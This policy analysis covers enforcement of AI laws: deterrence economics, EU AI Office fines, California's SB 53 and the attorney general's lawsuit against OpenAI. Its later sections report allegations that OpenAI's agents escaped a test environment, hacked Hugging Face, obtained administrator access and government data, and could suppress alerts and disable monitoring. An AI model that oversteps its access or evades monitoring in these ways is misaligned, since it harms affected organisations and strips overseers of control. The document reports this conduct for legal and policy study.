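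Regulators often impose fines far below the maximum. Soares reports that in July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. According to Lawfare, 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is more than €9 billion, so the fine was less than 0.3% of turnover. Fines at that rate wouldn't deter the AI developer with a 20% margin, even if it were certain to be punished.

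### Late and reduced fines

Becker's rule also treats the penalty as if the company paid it immediately. A company that can earn 8% a year on its money can cover a fine due in ten years by setting aside less than half of it today. With that delay, the chance of punishment needed for deterrence in the 20% margin example rises from 13% to about 28%.

In May 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for using rebates and payments between 2002 and 2007 to keep computer manufacturers from buying a competitor's chips. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the higher Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court annulled the entire fine in 2022. The Commission then imposed a new fine of €376 million in 2023 for the part of the conduct that the courts still considered illegal. In December 2025, eighteen years after the conduct had ended,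 the General Court reduced this to about €237 million, less than a quarter of the original amount.

The Intel case was unusually long, partly because the courts disagreed with the Commission about how to prove that the rebates harmed competition. AI cases could involve similar disputes over whether a developer's risk assessment was adequate. The AI Act lets the EU's courts cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a model provider, so a company with a good argument about a vague duty has a reason to appeal despite the risk of a larger fine.

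A fast-growing company benefits less from delay. The AI Act's cap on fines depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which in competition law the EU measures from the date of its decision, not the date of the breach. If it does the same under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer whose turnover triples during a ten-year case would also triple, which would more than cancel the benefit of paying late.

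### One press release and 210 inspections

Companies also worry about who will learn of their violations. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied a policy under which OSHA issued press releases about employers with serious violations. OSHA sent a release to local newspapers and trade publications if an employer's penalty exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Two of OSHA's ten regions adopted the policy in 2002 and the others in 2009, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

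An employer fined slightly more than the cutoff has probably behaved much like one fined slightly less, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson used this difference to measure how each release affected other workplaces, separately from the effect of a large fine.

After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's violations, it found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. Injuries also fell. Other research had found that an ordinary inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, so a press release probably improved compliance at neighbouring workplaces more than inspecting them would have. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

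He told Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that this estimate depended on some assumptions. It used a count of about 311 inspections that OSHA carried out, after a release, at other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles. A press release can replace hundreds of inspections only if hundreds of similar workplaces are likely to hear about it. There are about ten frontier developers, so a release about one could influence at most about nine others, though each might matter a great deal.

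The effect also depended on union strength. The American Economic Association reports that employers improved safety only where unions were strong. The most likely explanation is that bad publicity helped workers demand safer conditions. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but experienced ones can easily find another job, which may give them similar influence over an employer they consider reckless. It is uncertain whether they would use it, because OSHA's releases concerned dangers to the workers themselves, while AI safety breaches mostly endanger other people.

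Regulators can use publicity only if they are willing to name companies. The Commission didn't name the companies to which it sent information requests in August 2026. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and naming a company before establishing a breach could be unfair. But once the Commission has established that a company failed to publish a training summary, it could announce the breach at very little cost.

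### Investors, customers, insurers and licences

Becker's rule can include these other costs. If q is the probability that a breach becomes public and R is the resulting loss of business, the company complies when pF + qR > G. R can matter even if the regulator never imposes a fine. In the example above, losing about 2% of a year's sales would cancel the gain from releasing the model a week early, whatever the profit margin.

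Banks and hospitals may stop buying from an AI supplier that has ignored a safety law, or demand a contract that makes the supplier pay for any resulting harm. Investors may value a company less if it faces a large lawsuit, particularly when it is about to sell shares to the public and has to disclose its legal risks. Insurers can raise their prices or refuse to cover certain losses. It is unclear how strongly these pressures affect frontier developers, because customers often choose a model mainly for its abilities and price.

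Companies in some industries can lose their licence, which can cost far more than any fine. Frontier developers have no such licence in the EU, and the nearest equivalent is the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that earns a quarter of its sales in the EU at a 20% margin would lose roughly as much profit from seven months out of that market as from the maximum fine. It might lose more, because some customers wouldn't come back.

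The people who decide whether to skip a safety test may also have different interests from the company. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch date might take a risk that shareholders would reject, especially if the company pays the fine several years later. SB 53's civil penalty falls on the developer, so it does little to deter that executive unless the company holds the executive responsible.

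### Responsive regulation

Becker's model explains little about companies that obey the law because they think they should. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, assumes that most companies comply most of the time simply because it is the law, but that some comply only when it is profitable. He also thinks the same executive can be law-abiding in one situation and focused on profit in another. Some companies will therefore exploit a regulator that relies entirely on persuasion, while a regulator that mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of others.

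He developed his solution with the American legal scholar Ian Ayres in a 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, which gave the approach its name. The regulator starts with persuasion, becomes tougher if the company doesn't cooperate, and relaxes again if it does.

The political scientist John Scholz modelled the relationship between a regulator and a company as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side benefits from cooperation but is tempted to exploit the other. A company can save money by cheating a lenient regulator, while a regulator can punish a company that has tried to comply. If both do this, the result is costly evasion and litigation. Scholz argued that a regulator often does best with "tit for tat", cooperating until the company cheats, then punishing it, and forgiving it once it complies again.

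Braithwaite replaces the single punishment with a pyramid of increasingly severe measures. In his example, the regulator starts with persuasion. Each time a measure fails, it moves to the next, from a warning letter to a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because the regulator should resolve most cases there.

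Regulators have practical reasons to start with persuasion. It takes few resources, whereas Braithwaite notes that inspectors at a highly punitive mining agency would spend more time in court than in mines. Frequent punishment can also lead companies to look for loopholes and regulators to write ever more detailed rules to close them. He considers persuasion especially important where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in frontier AI.

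Regulators need a credible threat to back up persuasion. Some agencies have only one strong sanction, such as taking a television station off the air, which is so drastic that politicians and the public accept it only in extreme cases. Companies therefore don't take the threat seriously. This is the main objection to responsive regulation in such cases. Braithwaite's answer is to give regulators several intermediate sanctions that they can realistically use.

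Braithwaite also suggests that regulators with very severe powers may rarely need to use them. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group he calls "Benign Big Guns", which had enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks, but almost never used them. The data couldn't show whether these agencies achieved better compliance than others, and he presents the idea as a theory that needs further research. Companies might also have cooperated for other reasons, such as wanting to keep a good relationship with an agency they dealt with every week.

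California's AI law gives officials few options between receiving a report and suing for a penalty that is small for a large developer. The governor's proposed emergency shutdown power would add a severe sanction but no intermediate ones. If a developer filed an incomplete report, officials would probably hesitate to shut down a model that millions of people use.

The EU has more steps between dialogue and withdrawal, including model evaluations, binding commitments and fines. But companies may doubt that the EU will use the more severe ones against American developers. Soares reports that after the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The more often such threats seem to affect decisions, the less a company has to fear from refusing a request.

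In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of his theory, Braithwaite recognises that poor countries struggle to escalate enforcement against powerful corporations. He recommends that they build networks with other organisations that can add pressure. He also argues that companies will capture the regulator unless a third party, such as a public-interest group, is involved. The AI Act gives a modest version of this third-party role to a panel of independent scientists, which can alert the AI Office to large-scale risks.

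### How soon should the AI Office penalise companies?

Shortly before the Commission's fining powers began, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers, which is the lowest level of Braithwaite's pyramid. The Office had already relied on dialogue for a year, and an official's comments in March 2026 suggest that the results were mixed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory summary of training data.

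In July 2026 researchers, civil-society groups and politicians urged the Commission in an open letter to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. Bengio also sits on the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the Commission, according to Punto Informatico.

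The letter said that the system's credibility depended on "penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind it, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told The Next Web that companies should act to prevent harm instead of correcting their behaviour afterwards.

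Becker's model gives some support to early enforcement. Companies can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from what the regulator does. If the Commission imposes no penalties in the first few years, companies may conclude that p is low and spend less on compliance. Changing their minds later could be expensive, because the Commission would have to pursue several cases before they believed p had risen.

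The Commission also has good reasons to take its time. If it lost its first case in court, companies would lower their estimate of p, and a small office would have wasted months of staff time. Some apparent breaches may not be breaches yet. Providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before August 2025, according to a law firm's account of the new powers (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A company without a training summary might therefore have a valid defence, depending on when it released its model.

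The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that a regulator can act early without imposing fines early. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the first duties on large platforms taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Lawfare argues, without measuring the change, that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. The Commission issued the first fine under the act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case.

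The AI Office has moved at a similar pace and may open its first formal proceedings, against OpenAI and Anthropic, by January 2027. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the summer's hacking incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the AI Act has research exemptions.

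That case would be important but risky to bring first, because the companies could challenge both the Commission's reading of the exemption and its judgment of their risk assessments. A missing training summary for a model released after August 2025 would be much easier to prove. If a provider still hadn't published one after a formal request, even a modest fine would show other companies that the Commission was willing to impose penalties, and the Commission wouldn't have to win an argument about how to test a frontier model.

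## Enforcement discretion and the use of general law

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's freedom to choose which breaches to pursue, and under which law, even when it can prove them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months, although a watchdog group has repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking it. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking, but apparently under older laws that apply to all kinds of businesses.

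### Why courts rarely order a regulator to act

The leading American case on enforcement discretion is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Prisoners whom Texas and Oklahoma had sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop the states from using drugs for a purpose the agency had never approved. The agency refused, the prisoners sued, and the Court ruled for the agency.

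The justices reasoned that an agency can judge better than a court whether anyone broke the law, whether the agency would win, and whether the case is the best use of its staff. They added that an agency that declines to act isn't using its power to coerce anyone, so a court has less reason to intervene. They compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to charge a suspect.

Congress can overcome the presumption with a statute that tells an agency when it must act. The court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. A plaintiff would need evidence of such a policy, which is hard to find if officials decline one case after another.

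Air Alliance Houston could win its lawsuit against the Chemical Safety Board because Congress had ordered the Board to issue a reporting rule. The judge only had to enforce that order, not choose which companies the Board should pursue. SB 53 does not order the attorney general to bring any case. *Heckler* concerns federal agencies, but California's courts are also reluctant to tell prosecutors whom to sue. Someone who believes a developer has broken SB 53 can send the evidence to Bonta's office but can't make him sue.

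### Reasons for doing nothing

A regulator may take no action because it lacks the staff to investigate or the evidence to win, or because the statute doesn't cover the conduct. Officials may also have decided against the case for political reasons. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because regulators keep most investigations confidential and seldom explain why they dropped one.

Each problem needs a different solution. A larger budget won't help if the statute doesn't cover the conduct, and a clearer statute won't help if officials are afraid of driving a large employer out of the state. One problem can also be mistaken for another. Congress chose to keep OSHA inspectors away from small farms through a budget clause, although the effect resembles a shortage of money. New York City's regulator seemed to have little evidence that the hiring-software law was being broken until state auditors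 repeated its checks and found many more potential violations.

Outsiders can sometimes narrow down why a regulator has not enforced a law. Budget requests and job advertisements show whether it had anyone to enforce it. If the regulator asks legislators to amend the statute, it has probably found a gap. A political choice not to enforce is the hardest reason to establish, since officials can nearly always cite limited staff or uncertain evidence.

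### The Midas Project's allegations

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article that draws on Fortune, describes the dispute. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach a "high" level of cyber risk. The Midas Project said this level required extra safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

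The group's later allegation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to assess every new model in four risk categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It assigns each category a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards it must apply. In September the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published these levels for any major model released since May, listing the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

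OpenAI disputes the group's interpretation and says it complies with California law. It assessed the models under another internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that policy's highest cyber rating, "critical". The company says that framework is still the basis for managing the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how those practices fit regulatory requirements.

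This doesn't fully answer the allegation about loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of that risk. OpenAI's documentation for Astra discusses whether people can control the model, and describes a system that monitors it in real time for unwanted behaviour. But without a risk level, outsiders can't tell whether these are the safeguards OpenAI's framework requires.

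SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so the strength of the allegation depends partly on what OpenAI promised in its framework. If OpenAI promised only to assign a level, it may have done so and kept the result private. The allegation is much stronger if OpenAI promised to publish the level, or never assigned one. Bonta could find out whether it assigned one by demanding the internal assessments. He could also ask whether OpenAI met its separate duty to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it released each model.

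The February allegation would probably be harder to prove. If OpenAI's reading of its policy is right, the state would have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously for long periods. Experts could disagree about that even after testing the same model.

### Has California acted on them?

Bonta's office does not appear to have announced any action on the allegations, though it may be investigating them privately. If it isn't, a gap in the statute is unlikely to be the reason, at least for the missing risk levels, because SB 53 clearly covers a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The difficulty of proving a violation is a more plausible reason. Anyone can see that a level is missing from a public document, but OpenAI disputes what its framework required.

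Limited staff may also have played a part. Cease and colleagues reported that in November 2025 Bonta's office was still planning to hire AI specialists. If only a few people could assess a developer's safety tests, Bonta may have preferred to assign them to the Hugging Face attack.

California also has a financial reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI, but fear of offending the company is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Bonta later sued it over a more serious matter. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a projected surplus.

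### From investigation to subpoena

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in early September. He said his office was also watching whether the wider AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article.

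He already had some influence over OpenAI's safety practices. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI had neglected those reviews, he might have been able to enforce the agreement without relying on SB 53.

He then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. Some news reports date it to September and others to October. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* says he revealed it on a Thursday, apparently 1 October, and the California Department of Justice said he had served it the day before. The subpoena was part of a wider investigation that also covers other security incidents and the dangers of OpenAI's models.

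California Attorney General Rob Bonta could use general law to demand answers about events that OpenAI had never had to report, which Cal OES, the state office that receives incident reports, could not do. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

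Bonta has called these "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor.

### The complaint of 16 November

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. No court has ruled on his allegations.

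His first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it had strong safeguards while it used an escapable environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that the company ignored obvious signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

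In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites a report, published in October, in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

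The second claim is for public nuisance, which in California means a harm or danger that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers so many companies, public bodies and individuals that its benefits to society can't justify it. A judge would have to decide whether the danger was substantial and unreasonable, even though no one is known to have been injured at Hugging Face.

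Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers illegal, return money it obtained through them, and give up the profits. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000.

The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law. The court counted more than 240,000 violations, at $1,250 each. OpenAI's total may depend largely on how many Californians received the statements that Bonta calls deceptive.

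A court order requiring OpenAI to change its testing could affect the company more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that a judge could require safeguards such as better monitoring of agents.

### Does the case rely on SB 53?

The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can use it against a business that has broken another law. Bonta could in principle argue that OpenAI violated SB 53 and that the violation was also unfair competition. He could make the same argument about a violation of a law against computer hacking.

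Detailed press accounts of the complaint do not mention SB 53. They describe only penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, which suggests that Bonta isn't seeking penalties under SB 53. He may still argue that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" partly because it violated SB 53.

Bonta had good reason not to build the case on SB 53. Cal OES had already said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, and OpenAI would have quoted that in its defence. He could still have alleged that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework or made false statements about catastrophic risk, but the second claim would have faced SB 53's good-faith defence. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to mislead the public.

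OpenAI might respond that legislators considered losses of control when they wrote SB 53 and chose to regulate only those that hurt someone, but this defence looks weak. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has permitted, but it distinguished permitting conduct from failing to prohibit it. SB 53 leaves some incidents out of a reporting duty without permitting companies to cause them.

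### The obstruction allegation

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint says the company responded to his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", "self-serving blog posts" and several dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of the "full universe of incidents" it knew about. NPR reports a further allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

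OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had not found another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

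Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI published far more about the attack than SB 53 required, but it could still have withheld records that Bonta wanted. He sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, which gave the company little time to collect and review records of more than 80 incidents. The court may have to examine what he asked for, what deadlines he set and what OpenAI refused to provide.

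According to IBTimes UK, the complaint contains two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, so obstruction does not seem to be a separate claim. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Ho sees this as one of the case's main possible benefits. But if the parties settle early, the public may learn little from the case.

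### The Federal Trade Commission and other states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Myrow says the investigation followed the Hugging Face attack, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The FTC has not announced any findings.

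Even if the FTC finds deception, a penalty could take years, because the agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation. Instead it obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. In 2012, for example, the FTC finalized an order against Facebook for breaking its privacy promises. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

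Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, according to Myrow. This keeps evidence available without committing any of them to sue. Law360 describes California as the "latest" to subpoena OpenAI over hacking risks, which suggests that at least one other authority had already done so.

Most of the other state cases concern chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. At least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT by November, according to the Associated Press. Lyn's *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general jointly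 subpoenaed OpenAI in June about its treatment of users and their data.

Private organizations are also using the courts. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court to halt further AI development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026). They don't have to wait for a regulator to bring such a case, but they will have to persuade a judge that they are entitled to such a drastic order.

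### Does general law make AI statutes unnecessary?

Bonta's lawsuit gives opponents of AI statutes a useful example. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple," he told reporters, according to NPR. He said companies should not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. General laws already apply to every developer, whatever its revenue or computing power. They don't depend on new technical standards, and they have no start date for legislators to postpone. In this case, the state used them to sue over an attack that its own AI law did not require anyone to report.

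Under general law, a judge can order a company to stop a dangerous practice before it injures anyone, and Bonta is asking for such an order. Critics therefore overstate their case when they say that general law works only after someone has suffered harm. But Bonta opened his investigation only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the attack public. If both companies had kept quiet, he might never have asked about the other incidents. A reporting duty with a lower threshold could have alerted the state earlier.

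Public nuisance cases can also take many years. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued several manufacturers over lead paint in California homes, and other local governments joined the case. The trial court ruled against three companies in 2014, an appeals court narrowed the judgment in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta could get a temporary order much sooner if he persuaded a judge that the danger was urgent, but a final ruling could concern models that OpenAI had stopped using years earlier.

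General law also gives companies less guidance before a dispute. A developer that wants to comply has to guess how securely it must isolate a test, how closely it must watch its agents, and when it must stop. OpenAI's argument that every major developer has the same problem may help it, because courts often look at an industry's usual practice when deciding what was reasonable.

Following common industry practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A Californian judge could reach a similar conclusion about monitoring AI agents. Other developers would learn more about what courts expect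 only after OpenAI had litigated the question.

Bonta does not seem to think general law is enough. His office has advised businesses that existing laws cover AI. But in September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice, he and a bipartisan group of attorneys general cited the recent incidents in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. Attorneys general may want more powers, but they also know what is hard to prove under the laws they have.

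The evidence so far favours using both AI statutes and general law. SB 53 in its current form added little to the state's response to the Hugging Face attack, so passing an AI statute doesn't guarantee that a regulator will learn of an incident. General law gave Bonta broader powers to investigate and sue, but didn't require OpenAI to tell him anything until he asked. A statute that required developers to report such incidents and keep the relevant records would make general-law cases quicker to start and easier to prove.

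### Safety disclosures as evidence of deception

To prove deception, the state has to compare what a company told the public with what it did. AI statutes can help by making developers publish specific statements about safety. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that employees will monitor every test of a model's hacking ability, but its logs show that nobody watched some of the tests. The attorney general could use the framework as evidence of a misleading statement, and also sue the developer under SB 53 for failing to follow it.

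A company can be liable for statements about how it makes a product as well as statements about the product itself. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed an activist to sue Nike under the state's unfair-competition and false-advertising laws over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The case settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. OpenAI's assurances about its testing are similar, since customers may care whether the company conducts its tests safely even if they never see them.

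A safety framework is weaker evidence if it is vague or if few people have read it. OpenAI could argue that ordinary users don't read long technical documents, so they were unlikely to be misled by them. The state would have a stronger case if OpenAI had repeated the same promise in interviews or advertisements, or if business customers had relied on the framework when choosing a supplier.

Companies may also respond by disclosing less. Bonta's complaint draws on reports that OpenAI published voluntarily, so other developers may conclude that publishing such reports makes them easier to sue. Withholding a report that a statute requires is also risky, because it breaks the law. But a developer can still protect itself by promising less in its framework. Bonta could reduce the incentive to hide incidents by seeking lower penalties from companies that report them promptly, much as the Federal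 Aviation Administration does for pilots.

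## Industry influence on enforcement

Officials who can choose which breaches to pursue can face pressure over that choice. The best-known theory of how this happens comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth millions to each company it affects but cost each member of the public only a few dollars, so only the companies organise. Politicians need votes and campaign money, which an organised industry can supply. Stigler was especially interested in rules that protect established companies, such as licences that keep out competitors.

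A captured regulator serves the industry it supervises rather than the public. Companies can lobby lawfully without capturing the regulator. They are entitled to tell officials that a rule costs too much or won't work, and sometimes they are right.

Regulators also need to learn from industry. ProPublica's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that large parts of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guides to following its rules incorporate or endorse material from the industry's trade group. One guide covers how many hours key employees can work and what to do when someone is too tired. Plant operators know a lot about managing shifts and fatigue, but they also pay for the extra shifts. The EU accepts a similar conflict of interest when it lets companies' experts help draft standards for high-risk AI.

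A regulator may also agree with a company after weighing the evidence. Telling this apart from capture requires knowing whether the regulator would have made the same decision if the company had no power to reward or harm it. Researchers can rarely know this about a single decision, so they look for patterns across many.

### Where companies can apply pressure

After a law passes, companies can ask legislators to amend it or delay its requirements. While officials write the detailed rules, companies can send comments, meet White House reviewers and nominate experts to standards committees. They can also try to influence who runs the regulator. Voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, so donors can spend on the campaigns of the people who will decide whether to sue AI developers.

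Companies can also lobby to cut an enforcer's budget. In October 1999, while the US Justice Department was suing Microsoft for abusing its monopoly, the Washington Post reported that the company was lobbying Congress to cut funding for the department's antitrust division.

Finally, a company can press a regulator to drop or soften a particular case. This kind of influence is the hardest to observe because a regulator that decides not to act against a company usually doesn't have to record or explain the decision, whereas legislators have to vote on an amendment in public.

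### Business comments and final rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only the comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and businesses had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, likewise found that among more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House budget office, rules were more likely to change during review when interest groups lobbied. This was also true when only business groups lobbied, but Haeder and Yackee found no such effect for public interest groups.

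Businesses may do better partly because they send better evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments, which the agency has to answer for its rule to survive in court. They also dominated informal meetings with officials.

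A company's engineering data may give an agency a good reason to change a rule, but the outcome can still be biased if nobody else can afford to produce comparable data and point out what the company left out. The imbalance is probably greater for frontier AI, because developers hold most of the test results and outsiders often can't repeat the tests.

### Political spending and nuclear inspections

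Companies may be able to discourage enforcement without offering officials anything. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, proposed that political spending shows a regulator how willing a company is to fight its decisions. Fighting a well-connected company can use up an agency's time and political support, so the agency may prefer to inspect other companies.

Gordon and Hafer's mathematical model predicts that large political donors comply less than small ones, yet the regulator monitors them less. It also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems reduce their political spending. Gordon and Hafer tested both predictions using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence for the first prediction and weaker evidence for the second.

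### Lobbying and action against banks

Thomas Lambert studied how lobbying relates to enforcement at US commercial and savings banks in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019). He counted severe formal actions by the three federal agencies that supervise these banks. These actions include court-enforceable orders to stop an unsafe practice.

Regulators were 44.7% less likely to take severe action against banks that lobbied. For example, lobbying would have reduced a bank's 2% chance of facing such action to about 1.1%. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lambert adds that each additional year of lobbying experience reduced the probability by 11.4%.

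Lambert concluded that the results fit regulatory capture better than the other explanation he considered, that lobbying might give regulators accurate information that a bank is sound, so that they rightly leave it alone. If that were the reason, banks that lobbied should have performed better than others, but their risk of default was 12% higher and their return on assets was almost 50% lower. Lambert acknowledged that he couldn't rule out some role for information.

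Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2023), in *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*, defend the information explanation. They begin with a puzzle. If lobbying reduces the chance of getting caught, guilty companies have more reason to lobby than innocent ones. A regulator could then treat lobbying as a sign of guilt and first investigate the companies that lobby, which would make lobbying pointless.

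Their solution adds lobbying to Becker's model of deterrence. Suppose that an investigation finds evidence against a guilty company with probability p, and wrongly finds it against an innocent one with a lower probability, λp. If the punishment costs the company T, it can expect to lose pT by breaking the law and λpT by complying. It therefore breaks the law when its gain, g, satisfies

g > (1 − λ)pT

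With a punishment of $50 million, a 20% chance of detection and λ of 0.1, a company breaks the law if it would gain more than $9 million. A company that would gain only $100,000 will comply even if the regulator rarely checks it, while one that would gain $100 million will break the law even if punishment is certain. Lobbying here means paying to show the regulator the true value of this gain, g. The regulator can then investigate both kinds of company less and concentrate on those whose behaviour it can change, so even an official who cares only about the public may go easier on companies that lobby.

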